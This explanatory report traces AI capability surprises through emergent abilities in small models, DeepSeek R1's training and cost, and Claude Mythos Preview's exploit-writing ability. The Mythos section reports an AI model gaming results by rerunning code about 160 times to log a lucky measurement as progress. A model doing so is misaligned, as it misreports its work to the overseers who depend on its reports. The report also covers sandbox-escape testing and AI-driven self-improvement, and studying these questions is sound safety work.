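In one study, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the typical result changed from failure to success quite suddenly.

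Suppose, for example, that the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive model sizes. If a company trains one model of each size, the most likely single result is two failures followed by two successes, which has a probability of about 23%. That looks like a sharp threshold, even though the chance of success rose in even steps.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model. They erased part of one of Alibaba's small Qwen models and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every run failed. At 10% the runs split into failures and successes, and above 20% they all scored at least about as well as guessing. The split at 10% remained under a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

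This experiment is limited evidence about large models. Much of what the models in it learned or failed to learn was how to answer a multiple-choice question in the right format. Nobody can afford to train 80 copies of a leading model to see how they differ. Larger models also succeed more reliably, so luck should matter less for abilities well within their reach. It would matter most for abilities near the edge of what a model can do, which are the ones forecasters want to know about.

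Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of emergent capabilities. They used Pythia, a public family of models with saved copies from many points in training, and compared ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at quite different points in training, and whenever a run learned it, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

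The jumps coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a jump and put them into a copy of the model saved just before it. This alone recovered most of the improvement, so something in the model did change abruptly for these tasks. But the tasks were very simple and the models tiny, with at most 410 million parameters.

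### How far ahead researchers can see

OpenAI made the best-known successful prediction. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used smaller models to forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems and recorded the forecasts before training had finished. The forecasts were mostly accurate. According to Snell and colleagues, GPT-4 used 1,000 times as much computing power as the small models.

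OpenAI had made the task easier in two ways, though. It averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which changes smoothly, and it left out the 15 hardest problems. The report also includes a test, Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had been doing worse. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a decline.

The harder problem is to predict an ability that no existing model has. Snell and colleagues tried to do this with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They noticed that a fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher loss, so at an earlier stage of development, than one that only sees examples in its prompt. The more fine-tuning examples it gets, the earlier this happens. They describe the pattern with two equations:

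- score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B
- E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's loss, and B is roughly the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it then rises. The second equation relates E to D, the number of fine-tuning examples, and the researchers fit k, α and C to their data. They then reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a future model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

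Snell and colleagues fitted the equations to models with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were accurate on all four tests. How early they could make them varied:

| Test | Extra computing power needed before the ability appeared |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times |

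If the computing power behind the largest models grows fourfold every year, the method would give between six months and about a year of warning. A factor of 1,000 would give about five years, but that figure is for abilities that small models already show to some degree. The method also works only for abilities that somebody has thought of and collected examples for.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Only some of the other 28 rose suddenly. Others rose and fell, got worse as models improved, or were too noisy to show a trend. These irregular results on single tasks don't contradict Shah and colleagues, who assume smooth progress in general capabilities.

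Some of the irregularity comes from the tests. CommonsenseQA gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. One version of another test had the wrong answers marked as correct. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they expect better methods may remove some of the difficulty.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, a problem that *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) investigates. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 30% answers correctly if it divides the rest evenly among three wrong options, but fails if it gives one of them 40%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the model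 will divide probability among the wrong options.

### Newer forecasts

The 2026 studies give more hope of prediction, within limits. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment that used 0.01% of the target model's computing power to predict which of two sets of training data would be better, with more than 80% accuracy on five well-known benchmarks. Picking the better set is easier than predicting a score.

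Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show that even models with 4 million parameters follow a regular scaling curve if researchers tune their training settings thoroughly enough. They saw no pattern when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but got an accurate curve when they tried 256. They also rely on a finding, similar to Du and colleagues', that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss.

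A company can forecast a new model's abilities well from its predicted loss if it can test an existing model with the same loss. But a new leading model usually has a lower loss than any earlier model trained on the same data, so there is usually no comparable model to test.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that the best models reach with a given amount of computing power in their initial training. The estimates held for later models on four benchmarks, with errors within two percentage points. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the estimate, probably because developers had improved the later stages of training. An official who followed computing power alone would have underestimated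 AI's ability in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues tested their estimates only within the range of computing power they had already observed, so even the four successes may not extend to larger amounts.

Monitoring a model's internal components during training may also give warning of a new ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny models to copy repeated patterns. In each model, a simpler internal component formed before the ability appeared, typically 975 training steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. Watching the loss gave only 50 steps of notice.

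Howe then designed an artificial language in which that component was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could never gain the ability. Requiring a second sign removed the false alarms. One person did this work, on very small models, and the method requires an ability whose internal precursor researchers already understand. Nobody has identified such a precursor for the dangerous abilities that governments worry about.

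### How the case answers the four questions

Specialists correctly expected larger models to be better in general, but they did not foresee which abilities would appear or when. GPT-3's developers also misjudged what success on the word-sense test would require. There is no sign that any government had expectations about these abilities. Ganguli and colleagues warned policymakers in February 2022 that harmful abilities could appear just as unpredictably. Their warning was general and gave no date, and Dahl found that such warnings seldom lead to action.

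These surprises were of the mildest kind, felt mainly by the people who built and tested the models. No major response followed, and no planning assumption failed, because defence ministries do not rely on computers being unable to unscramble words.

Scaling caused most of the improvement. All-or-nothing scoring made some of it look more sudden than it was, and luck in training probably affected the timing. In some cases, models already had the ability, but earlier prompts hadn't brought it out.

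No one has disclosed that AI-driven research helped produce these abilities, and it could hardly have done so in the early cases, because the models were too weak to design their successors. The largest GPT-3 model still got a fifth of its three-digit additions wrong, and 87% of the programs that Google's model wrote did not solve the problem.

The case therefore weakens the first premise of the necessity argument, that ordinary progress is smooth enough for institutions to follow. Average performance improved smoothly, but someone who followed it closely could still be wrong about a particular ability. The case does not refute the argument's conclusion, because none of these abilities was important enough to upset a government's plans. That would take an unplanned ability in a field that governments depend on, such as the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

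## DeepSeek R1, January 2025

R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, could do little that an American model couldn't already do. OpenAI's o1 solved the same kinds of mathematics and programming problems, and DeepSeek claimed only to have matched it. Officials in Washington and investors were alarmed that a Chinese company had done this, apparently at very low cost.

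### What people had assumed

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, American policymakers assumed that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale.

Investors also believed that leading AI would require enormous spending on chips and that American companies would stay ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, had added nearly $3 trillion to its market value in three years. Stargate, a newly announced American project to build AI data centres, had a planned budget of $500 billion.

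### Three releases in two months

DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of R1 online on November 20 and claimed that it matched OpenAI's September release, o1-preview, on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Anyone could send the preview 50 messages a day for free. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item about the preview, reported similar results and said that DeepSeek planned to release R1 openly.

In late December DeepSeek released V3, the model it built R1 on. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million. On December 26, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, called that figure by far the most interesting detail. Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train one of its Llama models.

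On January 20 DeepSeek (2025) released R1 itself, under a licence that let anyone download it, change it and sell products based on it. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86% in a day. The company lost $589 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in one day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). By then the preview had been online for 68 days and V3's cost had been public for a month.

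### Trial and error on problems with known answers

DeepSeek first trained V3 in the usual way, to predict text, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the successful ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method, which they first applied to an experimental version called R1-Zero:

1. The model receives a problem in mathematics, programming or logic and writes 16 attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
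2. A program checks each attempt, by comparing the answer with the known one or by running the code on test cases. It also checks the format.
3. Each attempt gets a score relative to the group: its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

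Leaving the format reward aside, if a right answer earns 1 point and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it scores almost +4, so a rare success has a strong effect on training. But if all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

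V3 was good enough for this training to work. Before the training, it solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. After 10,400 rounds, R1-Zero solved 77.9%, and 86.7% when it submitted the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The training took about 198 hours on 512 chips.

Nobody had shown R1-Zero how to reason, but during training its attempts grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Some of these behaviors appeared quite suddenly. For example, it hardly used "wait" to interrupt its reasoning at first, but used it often after about round 8,000.

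R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3 and added further stages, including training on about 800,000 example answers. These stages made R1 much better at following instructions and handling everyday requests, but its AIME score of 79.8% was barely higher than R1-Zero's. R1 also improved little on V3 at software engineering, where checking an attempt takes so long that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning.

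The large gain in mathematics looks like an overhang. Guo and colleagues conclude that models like V3 already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock it. An outsider who tested V3 before those eight days of training would have learned little about what it could soon do. However, developing the method took much longer, and OpenAI's o1 had already shown that such results were possible.

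### What the cost figure leaves out

DeepSeek's papers give these costs, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, a chip that Nvidia developed for the Chinese market:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, initial training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, later stages | 124,000 | $248,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
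| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The last three stages cost $294,000, or 5% of the total. DeepSeek published that figure, its first cost estimate for R1, only later in 2025, in the journal Nature, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The figure that alarmed investors in January was the "$6 million" for V3.

Both figures exclude some of the cost of building R1 from nothing. DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report that the V3 figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and the R1 figure leaves out preparatory work with a smaller model on other chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, but the same chips can serve many projects, so that isn't the cost of R1 either. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates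 for V3 that range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

Even if the low figure had been complete, the world would not necessarily have needed fewer chips, because a model that reasons at length uses more computing power for every answer. Nvidia made a similar point on the day of the crash, when it praised R1 as a "perfect example" of getting better results by using more computing power when the model is run.

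### Learning from its own attempts

R1-Zero's progress, which Guo and colleagues call "self-evolution", was not recursive self-improvement, because R1-Zero did not design or build a successor. People chose the starting model, collected the problems, wrote the reward rules and decided how long training would last. One of them, Junxiao Song, had proposed the algorithm that compares attempts within a group. R1-Zero's scores jumped at round 8,200 because the team had just doubled the permitted length of an attempt.

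The training made the model better at solving problems but not at designing training. To make further progress, DeepSeek's researchers had to find harder problems, a better starting model or a better method themselves.

AI did help in smaller ways. A model from the R1 series supplied examples of reasoning for the last stage of V3's training. V3 then rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a readable form and judged some of the answers that DeepSeek used to train R1. An older DeepSeek model wrote test cases for programming problems. This might count as recursive self-improvement in Ord's very inclusive sense.

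It was not decisive, though, because R1-Zero learned without any such examples of reasoning and still scored within two points of R1 on AIME. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned something from them. That would be one company's model imitating another's, which would not need a self-improvement loop.

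### Why policymakers missed it

Langan Riekhof and Lin use R1 as their main case study. They write that the release shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, because academic papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened. A Hoover Institution summary goes further and describes R1 as "visible for months" in such sources.

The paper's evidence about researchers is weaker than it could be, because it comes from a discussion among Stanford faculty in February 2025, a month after the release, when hindsight may have made R1 seem less surprising. The dated record is more convincing. DeepSeek had already announced the preview, its approximate ability and the plan to release it, all in English on its own website. Anyone could read this without spies or the air-sampling flights that the Americans used to detect the Soviet atomic test in 1949.

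Langan Riekhof and Lin name two blind spots. The first is that officials had little regular contact with researchers in universities and companies, who had a more accurate picture of Chinese AI. The second, which they call a failure of imagination, is that China watchers believed better hardware was always the answer, so they expected a country without the best chips to fall behind. They did not consider that Chinese engineers might write software to suit the chips they had. Programmers had known how to do this for decades, but the practice fell out of favour as computing power became cheap.

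DeepSeek used several software techniques to make V3 more efficient. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves a great deal of computation. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but take less memory and are faster to calculate with. It also arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them.

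Hardware still mattered. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, and that Nvidia confirmed the H800s used for R1 had reached China before American restrictions took effect. R1 was therefore a poor test of whether export controls could slow China down later, though it did refute the belief that China could not build competitive AI.

### The objection that nothing had jumped

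Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued within days of the crash that people had misread the event. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes his calculation. He thought the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than those models, by a factor he put at two, so a cost about eight times lower would be "totally normal".

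The published figures fit this quite well. Amodei wrote that Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million. In a passage quoted by BGR, he concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were 7–10 months older, for a good deal less money.

Amodei ran a competitor and wanted stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. His calculation is also about V3, and R1-Zero may have been the more important result. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a repost of his essay, asked whether he was deliberately underrating R1-Zero, and quoted the team behind a well-known reasoning test, who considered it "significantly more important than R1". There is also some evidence of an unusual advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared models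 that anyone can download with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks, and found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1's release.

Even if Amodei was entirely right that costs were simply falling on trend, policymakers were still surprised. In a line that Willison quotes, he explained that the new element was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected savings. He added in an interview with ChinaTalk that the strongest reactions came from people who had not been following the field and had missed the earlier steps.

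As with Sputnik, people were surprised by who had built R1, so the surprise didn't require a capability jump. The objection therefore weakens the necessity argument more than it weakens the Hoover account. If R1 was an ordinary point on a public trend, then smooth, visible progress was not enough to keep policymakers informed, contrary to the argument's first premise.

### How large was the response?

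Langan Riekhof and Lin count R1 as a strategic technological surprise, which by their definition requires a major response, but they say little about what that response was. The fall in Nvidia's shares doesn't count, because investors do not make national policy. A 2025 report by a US House committee described DeepSeek as a tool for spying, stealing and getting around export controls. A commentator at the Brookings Institution argued that R1 showed the limits of those controls, whereas Amodei thought they should be stronger, as he had argued a few weeks before R1.

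These are signs of a serious policy argument, but not of new institutions or large shifts of money like those that followed Sputnik. R1's effects are also hard to separate from those of the chip policy already in place. R1 clearly broke an assumption, but it less clearly meets the second half of the test. If the Hoover judgement that the shock was strategic is right, R1 is a case of strategic surprise in which recursive self-improvement played no part.

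### The gap in late 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI caused a similar surprise in July 2026 when it released Kimi K3. Liu (2026) reports in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that the release revived doubts about the expensive American approach to AI, although analysts still expected demand for computing power to rise. That same week, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), an unnamed Anthropic executive had estimated the company's lead over Chinese rivals at 6 to 12 months. After the release, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded a site that ranks AI models, said that a gap he used to estimate at 6 to 9 months might now be 2 or 3.

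By the end of 2026, most estimates of how far publicly released Chinese models lagged behind American ones were around three or four months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that Moonshot's newest model had matched a closed American model within 93 days, though it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covered a Mozilla report that put the gap at four months. Epoch AI also found an average gap of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index, but it compared downloadable models with closed ones, regardless of country.

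Other measures of the gap between Chinese and American models can't easily be converted into months. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June 2026, and 10–15% worse on average over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026).

The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* put downloadable models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. An official who relied on public scores might therefore think China is closer than it is. All these estimates leave out unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than any of them.

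## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which was good at finding flaws in software but almost never succeeded in exploiting them. On April 7 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could do both, but did not make it generally available. Governments had more reason to worry about this new ability than about a language model learning to add, because anyone who can break into widely used software can reach almost any organisation.

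Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability, and a working method of attacking it an exploit. An attacker needs an exploit, but a defender can fix a vulnerability without writing one.

### From 2 exploits to 181

Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find vulnerabilities in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned these vulnerabilities into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment, and gained partial control of the program another 29 times.

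According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Mythos Preview received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had caused in Firefox. It made five attempts to build on each group and succeeded in 72% of the 250 attempts.

Nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful attacks on Firefox relied on the same two vulnerabilities, and the test left out several of the browser's outer defences. When Anthropic removed those two vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It used four vulnerabilities in all, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Mythos Preview was much better than the older models at picking a promising flaw and turning it into a working attack.

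Another internal test covers about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each run causes, from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, complete control over what the program does next. In about 7,000 runs, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3, and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, all in fully updated programs.

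The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a more gradual improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

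AISI would not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. Its test network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Other outside testers, whose results appear in the system card, found that Mythos Preview could not discover a new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox (an isolated environment that confines a program).

University researchers soon published harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that on one, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known vulnerabilities, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. On another, with 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome engine that runs web pages' code, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same software and budget. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, but the academics who wrote the Chrome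 test checked the results.

### A skill that came with other skills

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to do this, and that the skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That is plausible, because repairing software and attacking it involve much of the same work. Both require understanding unfamiliar code, guessing how it fails, testing the guess and continuing after many failures. A company that improves a model's programming may therefore also improve its ability to attack software.

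An exploit also has to work from beginning to end, so steady gains can have a sudden effect, as in the dispute over emergent abilities. Anthropic later published Firefox results that separate full exploits from partial control. They come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, a later model, and differ slightly from the April figures because the company had run the test again:

| Model | At least partial control | Full exploit |
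|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the first column rises by 18 points and the second by 62. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that even Opus 4.6 had gained partial control in about 23% of attempts. An observer who knew that figure in February might have suspected that full exploits were not far off, but one who knew only of two successes in several hundred attempts would have had little reason to. Even with partial credit, the rise from 23% to 87% is large for two months.

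The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that training taught hacking without that being the aim. Developers train models on huge numbers of programming tasks, and Anthropic has not said how many of its tasks involve security flaws. The company can evidently influence these skills, since Bathgate reports in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that Anthropic experimented with making Opus 4.7 worse at them. Its statement is therefore good evidence that nobody set out to build a hacking model, but weaker evidence that nothing in the training taught hacking.

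### Seven months ahead of trend

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is more certain than its lead over GPT-5.5.

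Epoch AI traces part of the disagreement to a mix-up between two versions of the model. Some outsiders had tested an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. It finished a second AISI network, which no other model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. Several of the older tests had also become too easy to show a difference.

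It is much less clear how far Mythos Preview improved at finding vulnerabilities, because no public test is hard enough to measure this. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so people were searching much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. A startup called AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had shown off, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one.

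Money makes a large difference in this work. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One found a serious 27-year-old flaw. That search cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. Exploits depend on spending too. AISI found that no model could complete its company network test with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester with a smaller budget might have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

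The best-known doubts about Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices. The maintainers had already checked curl's code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and Stenberg saw "no evidence" that it was better at this than the earlier tools. Epoch AI inferred that earlier AI had already found everything Mythos Preview would have found.

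Later discoveries make the curl result harder to interpret. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that volunteers who searched afterwards found 18 more vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. In the autumn, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* announced another 22, including a rather significant one. Evidently many flaws remained when Mythos Preview found only one. This supports Stenberg's low opinion of its search, but it also means that the earlier tools had missed many flaws.

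Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Outside experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports for Anthropic and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. This accuracy could matter a good deal, because people have to check each report before they fix anything.

### A bend in the capabilities index

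Anthropic also measured the jump in general ability, using its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To check whether progress had sped up, the company fitted one line to the scores of its older models and another to those of its newer models, then divided the second slope by the first.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on where the second line begins. Starting it at Opus 4.5 gives growth of 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the earlier rate of 15.5. Starting it at Opus 4.6 gives growth 4.28 times as fast as the earlier rate, but that line is drawn through only two models, released two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the line would have been a third less steep. Few tests were hard enough to measure the new model precisely, so Anthropic also gives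 its score a wide margin of error.

A more stable way to measure the jump is to compare it with the earlier trend, extended forward. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put that trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress. This lead may hold only for some kinds of work. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale found the model roughly on trend. His best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and to tasks that models do on their own.

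### Did AI build it?

The system card acknowledges that the index can't show what caused the bend, but argues that the gains Anthropic could identify are "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". If that is right, Mythos Preview was a large, unplanned jump in a dangerous skill that did not come from recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic gives four reasons:

1. It interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help.
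2. The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed. If AI did speed up that work, the credit belongs to older models, and nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.
3. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research also needs computing power, so Anthropic calculates that this would less than double the overall pace of progress. Doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.
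4. In the first weeks, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic looked into these claims, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out a person's plan.

Only the interviews bear directly on what caused the jump. The other reasons mostly concern the narrower question of whether Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. That threshold is roughly two years of AI progress in one year because of automated research. A model can fall well short of the threshold even if earlier models helped develop it.

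The interviews are also the evidence that outsiders are least able to check. Anthropic admits this, but says the details of the advance are too sensitive to publish. It gave external reviewers some additional information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an earlier Anthropic report, likewise noted that the company's case relied substantially on nonpublic evidence. Anthropic had some reason to prefer the answer it got from the interviews, since the other answer would have brought it closer to its own threshold. The people it interviewed may also have been inclined to credit themselves.

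Anthropic did use AI in building Mythos Preview. The system card states that the training data included text generated by other models. Anthropic's researchers were also already using AI tools, and Todd reports that in February their median estimate was that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. "No significant help" presumably means that people had the important ideas and would have had them without AI, since it can't mean that nobody used a coding assistant.

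Outside estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development make this plausible. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If AI had made everything at Anthropic 1.2 times as fast for a whole year, the company would have gained about 2.4 months, which is about half of the five-month lead on its index and a third of the seven-month lead in writing exploits. That figure is generous, because the earlier trend already included some help from AI.

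If AI had doubled the pace, however, five months would have been enough to produce the whole lead on the index. So the lead can be attributed to human research only if AI's help was modest. Most of the public evidence suggests that it was in early 2026. Todd reaches the same conclusion, partly because an earlier METR study found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR's later measurements at Anthropic found that AI was contributing more, but they also covered the months after Mythos Preview.

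In the system card, Anthropic says it holds its conclusion about automated research "with less confidence than for any prior model". In a survey of 18 staff, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Others reported that the model lacked judgement and did not check its work. In one example, it reran the same code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement that it could record as an improvement.

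### A larger model

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that Opus 4.7 was weaker, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the old trend on Anthropic's index. If AI had begun to speed up all of Anthropic's research, one would expect its next model to be ahead of trend too.

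This is useful but inconclusive evidence against a self-improvement loop already under way. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, so they had only seven weeks to use it on Opus 4.7. The comparison is less useful for hacking skills because Anthropic had tried to reduce them in Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.8 was also far behind Mythos Preview on the Firefox test.

The return to trend fits the simpler explanation that Mythos Preview was a much bigger model. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. He considers an unusually big training run and chance the two most plausible causes of the jump. Mowshowitz also attributes the gap to size. On this account, Anthropic gained several months of progress at once and would return to its usual pace unless it could keep making such large increases in model size.

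Anthropic's own account cites "specific human research advances", which is compatible with the model also being much larger, because a company may need new methods before it can train a much larger model successfully. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, since Anthropic has published neither the model's size nor the methods. Neither explanation requires AI to have designed its successor. At most, the public evidence supports the claim that AI tools brought the jump forward, perhaps by a couple of months.

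### Who saw it coming

Specialists expected AI to become better at hacking. AISI had been tracking these skills since 2023 and described them as "already rapidly improving" before Mythos Preview arrived. The size of Mythos Preview's improvement was harder to foresee. As late as March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them".

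That was true of Opus 4.6, but by then Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of its successor for at least a week. The public learned about the new model six weeks after the staff got it. A delay like this is fairly short and can occur without a secret loop of recursive self-improvement.

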